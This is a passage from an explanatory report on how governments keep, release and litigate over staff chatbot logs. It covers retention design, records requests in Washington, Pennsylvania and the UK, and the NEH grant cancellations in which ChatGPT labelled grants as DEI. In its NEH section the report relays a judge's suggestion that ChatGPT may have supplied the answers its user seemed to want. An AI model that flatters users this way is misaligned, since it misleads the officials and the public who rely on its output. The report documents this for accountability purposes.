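These retention periods often don't apply to every copy. The Treasury sends prompts, conversations and the names of uploaded files to its security center, but gives no specific retention period for that copy. An applicant's lawyer who hears that the Treasury deletes chats after 30 days should ask what the security center still has.

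The ICO's data protection staff spotted a similar problem when they asked whether prompts survived longer than 7 days "in recycle bins or similar". The project team accepted the point and restated the periods of 7 and 90 days, but its answer did not mention recycle bins. With Copilot, as described earlier, a hidden copy can outlast the stated period by about a week. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes an assessment for SURF, a Dutch education and research organization, which found that Microsoft keeps diagnostic data on Copilot use for up to 18 months. This includes data on how people use the service, but not the text of their chats.

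HHS reports that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization". If so, deleting a chat after 30 days would not remove what the model had already learned from it. The Treasury, by contrast, says that OpenAI does not train on its data.

Access rules can be just as loose. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* lets other agencies on the platform use their interaction logs "for their own purposes, including but not limited to" audits, oversight and records management. This sets almost no limit on why agencies may use the logs, so protection for staff depends on each agency's own policy.

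GSA and the Treasury classify chats under the schedule for transitory and intermediary records, a schedule that excludes evidence of decision-making. That may be right for most chats. The Treasury's privacy office says that using ChatGPT to support decisions may require a separate assessment, but if an official did so without asking, the chats would still be deleted after 30 days.

### Design choices and what they cost an investigator

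The simplest compromise is to delete text early and keep activity data longer. Activity data reveals less, and the agency can still show that an exchange took place if it stores salted hashes, as described earlier. But investigators can no longer read the exchange once the text is deleted, and activity data can still expose private information through file names like "Smith psychiatric report".

Pseudonyms protect staff from people casually browsing the logs. The agency replaces each official's name with a code and gives the list of codes to someone outside the official's chain of command, such as an inspector general. If an auditor finds that the official behind one code produced 30 of 40 faulty letters, the inspector general can look up whom to question. GSA mentions replacing identifiers with "non-reversible tokens" for some analysis. These tokens protect staff better, but nobody could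 use them to trace the 30 letters to their author. With either method, colleagues in an office of four people may still recognize the author from the cases.

Software can also keep personal details out of logs. GOV.UK Chat checks each question for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question before storing it and tells the user. This check is simple and catches the obvious cases, but it misses sensitive details that don't follow a pattern, such as a message about a violent husband and unpaid rent.

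Redaction can also remove evidence an investigator needs. If the software replaces every name with "[NAME]", a summary that mixes up two applicants looks normal. Using "[PERSON 1]" and "[PERSON 2]" would keep the error visible without identifying the applicants. Redaction can also go wrong, as it did with the police license-plate search logs discussed later.

An agency can also keep the full text but restrict access to it. GDS requires permission to use its administration system and logs every access, so there is a record if an employee looks out of curiosity. An agency could also require a second person to approve each search. This protects staff and applicants without deleting any text, but it slows urgent investigations, and if both people work for the agency, they can refuse a search that would embarrass it. Giving an ombudsman or inspector general independent access would solve most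 of the problem of refused searches.

Agencies can answer some questions without reading the logged text. When the UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated a pilot with 1,000 Copilot licenses, it took the percentage of active users from Microsoft's dashboard. Aggregate figures like this show whether staff use a tool, but not the reason for an individual refusal.

### A complaint after 14 months

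Suppose an immigration office keeps the text of chatbot conversations for six months and activity data for three years. An officer uses the agency's chatbot on March 3, 2025, and sends a refusal that lists jobs the applicant never held. The office deletes the text on September 3. The applicant finds a lawyer and complains on May 3, 2026. The office will keep the activity data until March 3, 2028.

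An investigator can still find the officer's account, the times of the exchanges, the model version and any files the chatbot opened. Those details largely resolve the complaint only if the chatbot opened another person's file. If the letter went out two minutes after the last output, it was probably barely checked, but that doesn't show where the invented jobs came from. The investigator also can't rerun the prompt, because it no longer exists.

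The office still has the text of chats from the last six months. The investigator can stop it from deleting those chats and check whether recent letters also contain invented duties. If many do, the system is probably at fault and other applicants need to hear about it. But the check means reading the files of people who never complained, so early deletion in one case has led to a wider intrusion into other people's records.

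Other settings would have left different evidence:

| What the office keeps | What remains after 14 months | Can the investigator trace the false duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Text for 7 days, activity data for 90 | The letter and the case file | No |
| Text for 6 months, activity data for 3 years | Times, model version, opened files | Only if the wrong file appears |
| Usage totals only | The letter and the case file | No |
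| Redacted text for 3 years, with a case code | Most of the wording, without names | Often, because job duties usually survive redaction |
| The full chat in the case file | Everything that passed through the chat | Usually |

An agency can use its own complaint history to choose how long to keep the text of chats. Suppose 40% of complaints arrive within 6 months of a decision and 95% within 18 months. Keeping the text for 18 months instead of 6 would let investigators read the chat in 95% of complaints instead of 40%, but would triple the amount of text that a thief could steal.

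### Whether monitoring changes how staff use AI

The best evidence that monitoring discourages AI use comes from outside government. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US remote workers to categorize images with AI recommendations. The workers could win a contract extension based on feedback from an HR evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did worse at the task. In an earlier online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people disregarded AI advice out of concern for how they looked to others, even with no money at stake.

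These results suggest that who sees the log matters. An officer may not mind a sealed log that only an inspector can open, but may stop asking the AI questions if a supervisor reads them every week. However, categorizing images is very different from deciding immigration cases. Relying less on the AI hurt performance in Almog's experiment, but it could improve decisions if the AI often invents facts.

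Automated monitoring may bother staff even when humans are involved. In *Let Me Check on You* (2026), 2,172 Dutch adults rated hypothetical workplaces with safety monitoring systems. They considered AI-based systems less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity than human supervisors, and adding human supervisors to the AI did not undo its negative effects on participants' ratings of the job. The experiment didn't cover logs of chatbot use, but an agency that plans to have AI scan its staff's prompts should expect some resentment.

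No published study seems to have measured whether logging leads government staff to use personal accounts. The mayor of Bellingham used chatbots without signing in, which shows that officials sometimes work outside the logs, but not that logging is the reason. Many of GSA's staff tried its chatbot even though GSA logged their use. An agency could test the question by introducing stricter logging in some offices before others and comparing how often each office's network connects to public chatbots. This comparison would miss use on private phones, which an anonymous survey could help measure.

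### Deleting early or keeping longer

Early deletion offers strong protection because nobody can steal, leak or misuse text that no longer exists. Access rules, by contrast, depend on every future administrator and manager following them. GSA lists "mission creep" among the risks of USAi, where authorized uses could expand without proper review. For example, an agency's new leadership could start using a security log to measure staff performance. Much of the personal information in prompts also duplicates records already held in case systems with their own protections.

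Deletion doesn't always remove every copy of a chat. *AI Can't Keep Your Secrets* (2025), a privacy alert, warns that caches and backups may preserve chats and that courts can compel vendors to keep them, as one court did with ChatGPT conversations in a case discussed later. Early deletion can also favor officers over applicants. An officer can save a chat that shows careful work and let an embarrassing one expire, while the applicant can't save either because she doesn't know they exist.

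Deleting an AI chat log early in the name of an applicant's privacy may mostly protect the agency. The applicant has reason to fear a leak, but she is also the person most likely to need the log if the agency refuses her application. The agency could tell her in the refusal letter that it used AI, when it will delete the log, and how to ask for a delay.

Keeping chats about applicants in their case files, as suggested earlier, adds little risk to their privacy, since the files already contain most of the same details. The officer loses some privacy, but only over work on an official decision. The agency can delete chats used for brainstorming, translation and routine editing within weeks. Conversations with public chatbots like GOV.UK Chat fall between these two cases, because a wrong answer about a tax deadline can cost someone money, and they may need the chat to prove what the government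 told them. The Government Digital Service could let users download their conversations, then delete its own copy sooner or unlink it from their accounts.

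## Answering public requests for AI logs

Anyone can use a freedom of information law to ask an agency for its AI logs, but the agency makes the initial decision on the request. It has to determine whether it holds the chats, whether its staff can find them, whether an exemption lets it withhold any of the text, and how much work a release would take. If the agency has already deleted a chat under its retention rules, it usually has nothing to disclose.

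US agencies are answering these requests with almost no guidance from judges. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision applying federal or state records law to officials' conversations with chatbots, the lawyer Steve Zansberg wrote in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026).

### What Washington's cities released

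The best-known request came from Nate Sanford, a reporter for Cascade PBS and KNKX, the two public media outlets discussed earlier. He asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Sanford focused on Bellingham and Everett because they responded fastest and most fully, not because their staff used AI unusually often. Both sent chats from nearly every city department, while Seattle was still sending its records in installments when the stories ran in August 2025.

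In most of the chats, staff did mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. Some chats fed into more important work, such as the plans that guide each city's development. One Everett employee used ChatGPT to write large parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money, along with more than 20 letters of support for local officials and organizations to sign. The final application included 23 of these letters as separate endorsements, and almost all were identical to ChatGPT's drafts.

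The logs also recorded errors. ChatGPT made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, and in a draft policy for Everett's police it cited a state law that doesn't exist. Staff corrected most of the errors that Sanford found in drafts of official documents, so the release supported the cities' claim that people review what the AI writes.

Public records requests can show residents when officials used AI to write to them. Bre Garcia emailed the city of Bellingham to complain about an unplowed street and thought the reply sounded as if nobody had read her message. A city employee had pasted her email into ChatGPT, asked for a response saying that crews had been out plowing, and added four words to the result. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) reports that Garcia learned this when the reporters sent her a screenshot. State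 guidelines call for labels on AI-generated content that give the model, the prompt and the name of the human reviewer, but none of the records in the investigation had one.

The cities redacted some chats before releasing them. Bellingham removed much of a conversation about code for tracking homeless encampments, because publishing it could have helped hackers. Records officers also removed performance reviews and details of an open police case. Other sensitive material stayed in because it didn't meet the legal threshold for redaction. The released pages include staff asking for help with a college essay and with turning down a birthday invitation, which shows that logs from work accounts can reveal details of employees' private lives.

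The stories led Snohomish County's council to realize that it needed an AI policy, and it began assembling a group of about 40 residents to write one. They also prompted reporters elsewhere to file similar requests. In Chattanooga, reporters found that the city had used AI to write its AI policy, as Bellingham had. Researchers at Stanford plan to file hundreds of requests and build a public collection of government chat logs, Sanford said in Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*.

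### The Bellingham contract

The most serious finding from the same release came out later. In January 2026, KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* described chats in which a city employee appeared to be steering a large contract toward one company.

The employee was in charge of replacing the city's software for utility bills. After five vendors gave demonstrations, the staff involved had two favorites, VertexOne and Origin SmartCity, and strongly preferred VertexOne, according to the employee. State law generally requires competitive bidding. The employee drafted an email calling that process "jumping through hoops" and asked ChatGPT to make the line more respectful. The city's purchasing manager insisted on an ordinary bidding round.

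On March 13, 2025, the employee began drafting the bid documents with ChatGPT. One prompt asked for requirements that "would favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City." ChatGPT generated five, and two appear word for word in the final list. ChatGPT had also written that Origin SmartCity used another company's software for part of its product. The employee asked for a requirement that vendors not build on someone else's platform, then told ChatGPT to tailor it to exclude Origin SmartCity "without explicitly saying so." The resulting requirement also went into the final list unchanged.

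Sanford matched at least 16 of the 350 requirements to ChatGPT's output. The city accepted bids for 13 days, the legal minimum, and 13 companies applied. The employee sat on the committee that scored the bids. VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin SmartCity's 190, but its bid was higher, at about $2.5 million for five years compared with Origin SmartCity's $1.45 million.

The chats are strong evidence of the employee's intent, which is usually the hardest part to prove. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud, told Sanford that biased requirements tend to be technical and hard for outsiders to spot, and that a whistleblower normally exposes them. An activity log would have shown only that the employee used ChatGPT in March.

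But the chats don't show that the requirements decided who won the contract. The committee gave VertexOne perfect scores in every category except cost, and its members may have preferred the product anyway. The records also contain no sign that the employee had a financial interest in any bidder. Hamilton called the exchanges a "major red flag" but said he couldn't reach a legal conclusion without all the facts.

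Bellingham hired an independent investigator after the reporters asked for comment in December 2025. The city had released the chats months earlier, so its staff had apparently handled them without anyone raising concerns. Mayor Kim Lund said early on that the messages didn't show the full context. The city expected to finish the investigation in early 2026 but doesn't seem to have published a result, and nobody has publicly concluded that the employee did anything wrong.

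### An ordinance in Georgia

A second case shows how a log can add to a known problem. In March 2026 the council of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, approved rules for data centers without the public hearing that state law requires before zoning decisions. The city manager, Lee Spell, later gave the reporter Steven Hsieh an export of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) relays Hsieh's reporting for the publication Transformer.

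Spell had pasted rules proposed in another Georgia county into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The result restricted large data centers to certain industrial zones, including a "heavy industrial" zone that doesn't exist in Kingsland's code. Just before the council approved the rules, one member complimented them and admitted not knowing who wrote them. In April an environmental group's representative told Spell about the missing hearing. Later that day, while drafting an email to her, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a passage so that it didn't sound as if the city had broken the law. He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

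The city had started to act before the log became public. In May it said it was considering a 90-day suspension of the ordinance because "more work needs to be done," and the notice included an apology from the city manager, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The log records how the text was produced, so a reader can compare the source document with ChatGPT's output and check whether the nonexistent zone came from the other county's rules or from the chatbot.

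### Whether the agency holds the chats and can find them

A requester has a right only to records that the agency holds, but a chat may be on a company's server or in an employee's personal account. State guidance mostly favors disclosure. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) concludes that they are whenever the input and output relate to public business. North Carolina agencies must release prompts and outputs unless an exception applies, according to the UNC School of Government. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration is more cautious and advises agencies to ask their lawyers or the state's public access counselor.

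An agency may have to disclose AI logs even if a vendor stores them. California's public records law covers any writing about public business that an agency prepares, uses or retains. Choi (2026) reasons in *Public Records Act Meets AI* that chats are likely to be public records if the agency can retrieve them, because employees prepare the prompts and use the outputs. In Ireland, a record on an unofficial system falls under freedom of information law if it relates to the body's official work and the body has a legal right to obtain it, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information*. The UK's ICO says that if an AI tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the public body must search the tool.

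An agency can still miss chats by asking the wrong question. In July 2023, Rose Terse asked several police departments for their ChatGPT histories since March. Within a week, the city of Tacoma, Washington, replied that it had found no records, explaining, "This is not a program the Tacoma Police Department use" (Terse, 2023, *ChatGPT chat history (Tacoma Police Department)*).

That may have been true. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and few officers may have tried it. But nothing in the reply suggests that anyone asked them. A department that never bought a program can truthfully say it doesn't use it, even if its employees use the free version. Many of Everett's staff used free versions, and some of the histories the city released in 2025 go back to 2023. They include one from an Everett police officer, and Bellingham released a detective's.

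For a better search, the agency would ask every employee about every chatbot account they use for work, including personal ones, and check the answers against the network's record of visits to chatbot sites. If the agency has its own searchable store of prompts and outputs, one person can search the official tool's logs in an afternoon. The requester can help by naming the tools, the dates and the employees or offices, and by asking how the agency searched.

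### The exemption for internal deliberation

Most freedom of information laws let agencies withhold some of their internal debate. In US federal law, this protection is called the deliberative process privilege and falls under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act. To qualify, a text must be both predecisional, meaning that it comes from before the decision it concerns, and deliberative, meaning that it reflects the agency's weighing of what to do.

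The exemption for internal deliberations is meant to let officials give frank advice without worrying about how it would look in a newspaper. It generally doesn't cover facts that the agency can separate from the advice. A draft can lose its protection if the agency adopts the draft's reasoning as its official explanation. Since 2016, to withhold a record, an agency has also had to reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects.

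The immigration officer's chat from the retention example contains text of several kinds, and the exemption would probably affect them differently:

| Text in the chat | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|
| A prompt asking whether the applicant has the required experience | Strong, because it shows the officer weighing the decision |
| Job duties copied from the application | Weak, because they are facts that the applicant supplied |
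| The draft approval that the officer discarded | Strong, because it is a draft the agency never adopted |
| The refusal that the officer sent almost unchanged | Weak for the wording that the applicant has already received |
| A later prompt about how to answer her complaint | Weak as to the refusal, though the agency could call the reply a new decision |

The applicant needs the discarded approval most. It is worth keeping because it shows how the officer reached the decision, but the agency can try to withhold it for the same reason. The agency could therefore follow every retention rule and still give her nothing useful.

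It is debatable whether Exemption 5 should protect a chatbot's output. Agencies can argue that a draft from ChatGPT is no different from one by a junior colleague, which the exemption would normally cover. But the exemption exists to keep advisers frank, and publishing a chatbot's answers won't make its later ones less frank. That reasoning doesn't extend to prompts, which are the official's own words. Releasing only the outputs wouldn't fully protect the official either, since an answer often repeats the question. Exemption 5 also covers memos within and between agencies, and a chat with a company's software may not count as internal. An agency would probably compare the chatbot to a word processor or to an outside consultant, whose advice courts sometimes treat as internal.

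Critics saw the dispute coming. One of them, quoted in FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws*, said that agencies already abused the privilege and would probably apply it to some AI material. Agencies' answers since then have varied widely. The table combines Zansberg's examples with the Washington release and a Pennsylvania case reported in WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026):

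| Agency | Chats requested | Answer | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingham and Everett, Washington | Two years of staff chats | Released, with redactions | Security, staff privacy, an open police case |
| Texas Department of Transportation | Staff chats with ChatGPT | Released many | None reported |
| More than two dozen Pennsylvania state agencies | Staff chats with ChatGPT | Released one | Personal working notes and internal deliberation |
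| US Department of Housing and Urban Development | Prompts and responses used in making policy | Refused | Internal deliberation |
| Colorado Springs, Colorado | The mayor's chats | Refused | Internal deliberation and work product for elected officials |

Part of the difference comes from the laws. Washington State courts stop protecting internal deliberation once the agency has carried out the decision, while the federal privilege can last long afterward.

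The clearest ruling so far is from Pennsylvania. In 2025 the public radio station WITF asked the governor's office for its AI chats, and the office refused. In February 2026 the state's independent Office of Open Records, which hears appeals, largely sided with the governor. The decision doesn't exempt every chat. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, says each one is "presumptively public" until the agency proves an exemption applies.

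Agencies may be able to prove that most chats are exempt. Pennsylvania allows staff to use generative AI only for drafts that a person reviews before publication, and the governor's office described the chats as "research and initial drafting." If every employee follows the policy, nearly every chat comes before a final document and looks exempt, so the review requirement, which is meant to keep humans in charge, also helps keep the AI's contribution secret.

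The one chat that WITF received shows what the public could learn from the others. About 300 state employees used OpenAI's tool. One of them asked ChatGPT to summarize an article on zoning reform and then asked whether the proposals had succeeded in other states. ChatGPT praised the results in California, Oregon and Washington. Some of its answer resembles the governor's later housing plan. The administration said that the summary "did not meaningfully influence" the plan and that the plan therefore needed no AI label. This is plausible because housing advocates commonly make the same proposals. But outsiders could ask about the resemblance only because the administration had released the chat.

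The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells public bodies to release AI output even if it is inaccurate, unless an exemption applies, and to explain any doubts they have about it to the requester.

### What the UK cost limit allows

Four requests to the UK's technology department in early 2025 show how much the answer can depend on a request's wording and size. The first concerned Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, who had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job.

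| Date of request | What the requester wanted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| January 14 | Kyle's full ChatGPT history, as exported from his account | Refused on February 11 because of cost |
| February 11 | A plain text copy of Kyle's official prompts and the responses | Released on March 11 |
| March 14 | Official chats of four other ministers with any generative AI | Refused on April 10 as too burdensome |
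| March 29 | Chatbot records of the department's employees | Refused on April 10 |

Peter Kyle's ChatGPT account contained both personal and official chats. In *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted that it held the official chats, even though the requester had suggested that the account might be Kyle's own. It said it didn't hold the personal ones, because under UK law a public body holds information only if it has an appropriate connection to it. Someone therefore had to separate the two, and the requester couldn't check the sorting. A separate account for official work would have avoided most of this sorting.

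The department also gave this sorting as a reason to refuse a request. A ChatGPT export includes a readable page of conversations and a data file that is much harder to read. The department said that converting the data file and picking out the official material would cost more than the law requires it to spend. In the same refusal, it told the requester that it could extract plain text from the readable page within the limit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that the requester then asked for the chats in that form and received them.

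The limit for central government is £600. The law values staff time at £25 an hour:

£600 ÷ £25 = 24 hours

Most other public bodies, such as local councils, have a limit of £450, which allows 18 hours of staff time. The limit covers time spent checking whether they hold the information, finding it, retrieving it, and extracting it from a larger file, but not time spent reading for exemptions and redacting.

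Kingsland's export gives a realistic size for one heavy user's history. If a British department had 1,974 sessions and needed a minute for each to separate official from personal ones, the work would take:

1,974 minutes ÷ 60 = 32.9 hours
32.9 × £25 = about £820

The department could refuse, but those sessions average about 56 a month over 35 months. A request for two years of them would cover roughly 1,350 sessions and take 22.6 hours, or about £564, which is under the limit. For requests that cover many people, collecting the logs can be enough to exceed the limit. If each employee needs ten minutes to export and send a history, 24 hours would cover only 144 people. An agency with a central store that staff can search by date and office would have a much weaker case for refusing on cost.

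Redaction can take far longer than extraction. At five minutes per session, redacting the logs for the two-year request would take another 113 hours, none of which counts toward the limit. But under section 14 of the UK Freedom of Information Act, a public body can refuse a request as vexatious if answering it would place a "grossly oppressive" burden on the body's resources, even if the requester is sincere and the subject matters to the public.

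The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used this ground to refuse the request about the four other ministers. The ICO considers such a refusal likely to be viable when the requester wants a large volume of information, the body has real concerns that some of it is exempt, and the exempt parts are too scattered to isolate easily. In *ChatGPT history for ministers in DSIT* (2025), the department said the request met all three criteria, but it gave no figure for the pages or hours involved.

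Parts of the letter don't fit the request. It advises the requester to narrow the request to specific ministers, though the request already named four. It also refers to an email with a particular subject line, but the request mentions no email. The department had probably reused text from another refusal, which makes it hard to tell how closely anyone had looked at these ministers' chats. The requester could have asked for one minister's chats from one month, and complained to the ICO if the department still refused.

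The request for employees' chats was much broader. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused it after 12 days (*Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025).

Chatbots also add to public bodies' workload when people use them to write requests. The ICO says that people have begun doing this, and that the resulting requests can be long, repetitive and broader than the requester intended. It suggests that this use of AI may explain why many public bodies received more requests in 2025. Such requests are generally still valid, but public bodies can more easily refuse them on grounds of cost or burden, so a requester is better off writing two precise sentences.

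### Refusing to say whether staff use AI

An agency can also decline to say whether it has any relevant records. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, asked the UK tax authority, HMRC, whether the team that checks claims for this relief used language models such as ChatGPT. Elsbury said taxpayers were getting letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning.

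HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, saying its release could harm tax collection. When Elsbury complained to the ICO, HMRC said it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding anything. The ICO agreed, reasoning that even a yes or no would help people defraud the system.

A tribunal overturned that decision in 2025, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). The tribunal compared HMRC's change of position to forcing a genie back into its bottle. HMRC had offered no evidence that confirming or denying its use of language models would lead to more fraud. The tribunal would have ruled against HMRC even if it had been entitled to rely on the exemption, because the tribunal gave considerable weight to Elsbury's arguments about accountability, taxpayers' trust and the risk of discouraging honest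 claims.

The tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to confirm whether it held the information, and then to release it or cite another exemption. It didn't order HMRC to hand over any prompts, and its rulings don't bind later tribunals. HMRC's early confirmation hurt its case, so another agency might refuse to confirm or deny from the start. That agency would still have to show how a yes or no could cause harm, which is difficult if it has already announced that its staff use AI.

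## Preserving and using AI logs in lawsuits

Someone who sues an agency can often learn more than someone who files a public records request. A court can order the agency to hand over its AI logs, lawyers can question officials under oath about what they typed, and a judge can penalize the agency for losing relevant logs. But the logs must still exist when the lawsuit begins, and most AI tools automatically delete chats after a set period.

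### When the duty to preserve begins

In US federal courts and most state courts, a party must preserve relevant electronic material once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Recent rulings have confirmed that this material can include AI prompts and outputs, according to the law firm K&L Gates' guidance note *Preserving AI-Generated ESI In Anticipation Of Litigation* (2026). The duty can begin long before anyone files a complaint, and a lawyer's letter threatening to sue is normally enough to trigger it.

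Suppose a US immigration office deletes chats after 30 days, and an officer uses its chatbot when refusing an application on March 3. The chat will be deleted on April 2. If a letter from the applicant's lawyer threatening to sue arrives on March 20, the office has 13 days to stop the deletion. If the letter arrives on April 20, the chat is already gone, and the office usually can't be penalized under the rules on evidence, because it had no reason to expect this lawsuit when the software deleted the chat. The office may still have broken records law. A lawyer who suspects that AI played a part in a refusal should therefore write to the agency immediately, naming the officer, the tool and the dates.

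### What a litigation hold has to cover

The usual litigation hold is an email that tells certain employees not to delete anything. K&L Gates warns that this may fail for AI tools, because the agency's or vendor's settings can keep deleting chats even if every employee complies. Someone with administrator rights has to suspend the deletion, save existing records and, if logging is off, turn it on. The firm also advises naming the approved tools in the hold and stating that it covers prompts, outputs and metadata.

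For the immigration officer's chat, a complete hold would cover every place a copy might be, including Copilot's hidden mailbox folder, OpenAI's compliance data, the security staff's copy and any personal account the officer used. A hold can't preserve the model, so if the vendor plans to retire it, both sides should agree on a set of test runs while the model is still available.

K&L Gates also advises against keeping too much, saying that organizations can often discard exploratory prompts and drafts that did not inform a decision. That is reasonable for a private company with no pending dispute, but an agency also has to follow its retention schedules. A litigation hold overrides those schedules for anything relevant to the lawsuit.

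### The penalty for lost evidence

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic evidence in federal civil cases. A judge works through three questions:

1. Does the rule apply? It does only if the party should have preserved the material, lost it because it failed to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it from another source.
2. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss.
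3. Did the party intend to keep the evidence from the other side? If so, the judge can presume that the lost material was unfavorable, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case against the party.

The third finding is hard to get. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled that negligence is not enough for the severe penalties. An agency that forgot to switch off its 30-day timer would probably face only the milder measures, and only if the applicant could show harm.

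It is hard for someone who has never seen a chat to show that its loss caused harm. K&L Gates expects courts to be more willing to find harm when AI data is lost, because prompts and outputs may contain reasoning that the final document leaves out. If an activity log shows that the officer exchanged six messages with the chatbot about the applicant's file just before sending the refusal, the judge has a concrete reason to think the missing text mattered.

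### Discovery and the administrative record

Many lawsuits against US agencies never reach discovery, the stage in which the challenger can demand emails and spreadsheets and question officials under oath. When someone challenges a decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the court usually reviews it on the administrative record, the file of material that the agency considered. The agency compiles this file itself, and courts presume it is complete unless the challenger gives them a good reason to doubt it.

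Applicants have a large stake in whether prompts belong in the administrative record. If prompts don't, the agency can give the court only the application, the case notes and the refusal letter, and nobody outside the agency will learn that a chatbot was involved.

Agencies have a strong argument for leaving prompts out of the record. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many cases against agencies, held in *Oceana v. Ross* that documents reflecting an agency's internal deliberations are not part of the record. The agency doesn't have to list them unless there is evidence of bad faith. An officer's prompt asking whether an applicant qualifies looks deliberative, much as it does under the exemption for internal debate in freedom of information law.

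Challengers can reply that the record must include everything that decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". An officer who reads an AI summary instead of the file has considered the summary. It is less clear whether the prompt belongs in the record, but it may contain the test that the officer applied. If an official asks a chatbot the same question about a thousand cases and uses the answers to sort them, the question works more like a rule than a draft, and a court can't judge the decisions without knowing it.

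No appeals court seems to have decided the question. A trial court in New York came close in the most detailed case so far about an agency's use of a chatbot.

### How ChatGPT helped cancel humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government canceled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, a writers' organization and individual grant holders sued. On May 7, 2026, Judge McMahon ruled for them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

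The grants were selected in several steps. President Trump had issued executive orders against funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH's staff rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to these subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had no experience with grants, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and put some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

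Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had marked as not applicable. He submitted each grant's short description with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in less than 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, counted 1,162 descriptions submitted this way (ACLS, 2026). Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

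The prompt made a yes very easy to reach. Almost any project in the humanities has some connection to culture, history or access, and "at all" made the faintest connection enough. These are some of the grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in short |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials to favor plastics |
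| An edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Repairs to the oldest building in Albany, a Dutch colonial house | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion |
| Digital copies of old medical books with paper flaps | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |

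Other labels were less absurd but hurt the government just as much in court. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project would recognize their contributions. Its answer was no for a project in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would discuss books about war, because that one "focuses on veterans". Its answer was also yes for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis forced into slave labor.

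McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have sensed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, since chatbots tend to give users the answers they seem to want, but the case contains no direct evidence of it. The prompt's low bar, set by the words "at all", and its lack of a definition of DEI could explain most of the odd answers. An investigator could test this by resubmitting the same descriptions with a definition and without "at all", then counting how many answers changed.

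Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that had a column headed "DEI Rationale", and sent it to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair. No one told McDonald that ChatGPT had written any of it, and he assumed that Fox's team had written the rationales. On April 1 he emailed Fox that there was "no justification" for canceling projects whose rationales made clear that they had no DEI component. He later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, and agreed that several of the rationales made no sense.

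In the same email, McDonald conceded to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The cancellation notices carried McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed in. The notices cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. A historian who received one therefore could not tell how the government had chosen the grant for cancellation.

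### How the evidence came out

The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents. In December 2025, Judge McMahon found that the record was incomplete because it contained no contemporaneous explanation of how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria or what information they looked at. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which first revealed the use of ChatGPT.

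McMahon treated the selection method, including the use of AI, as something the record should have shown. That supports challengers who want prompts included. It doesn't settle whether prompts belong in the record in ordinary cases, because the first record was so thin that the judge didn't have to decide whether a single prompt would have been deliberative.

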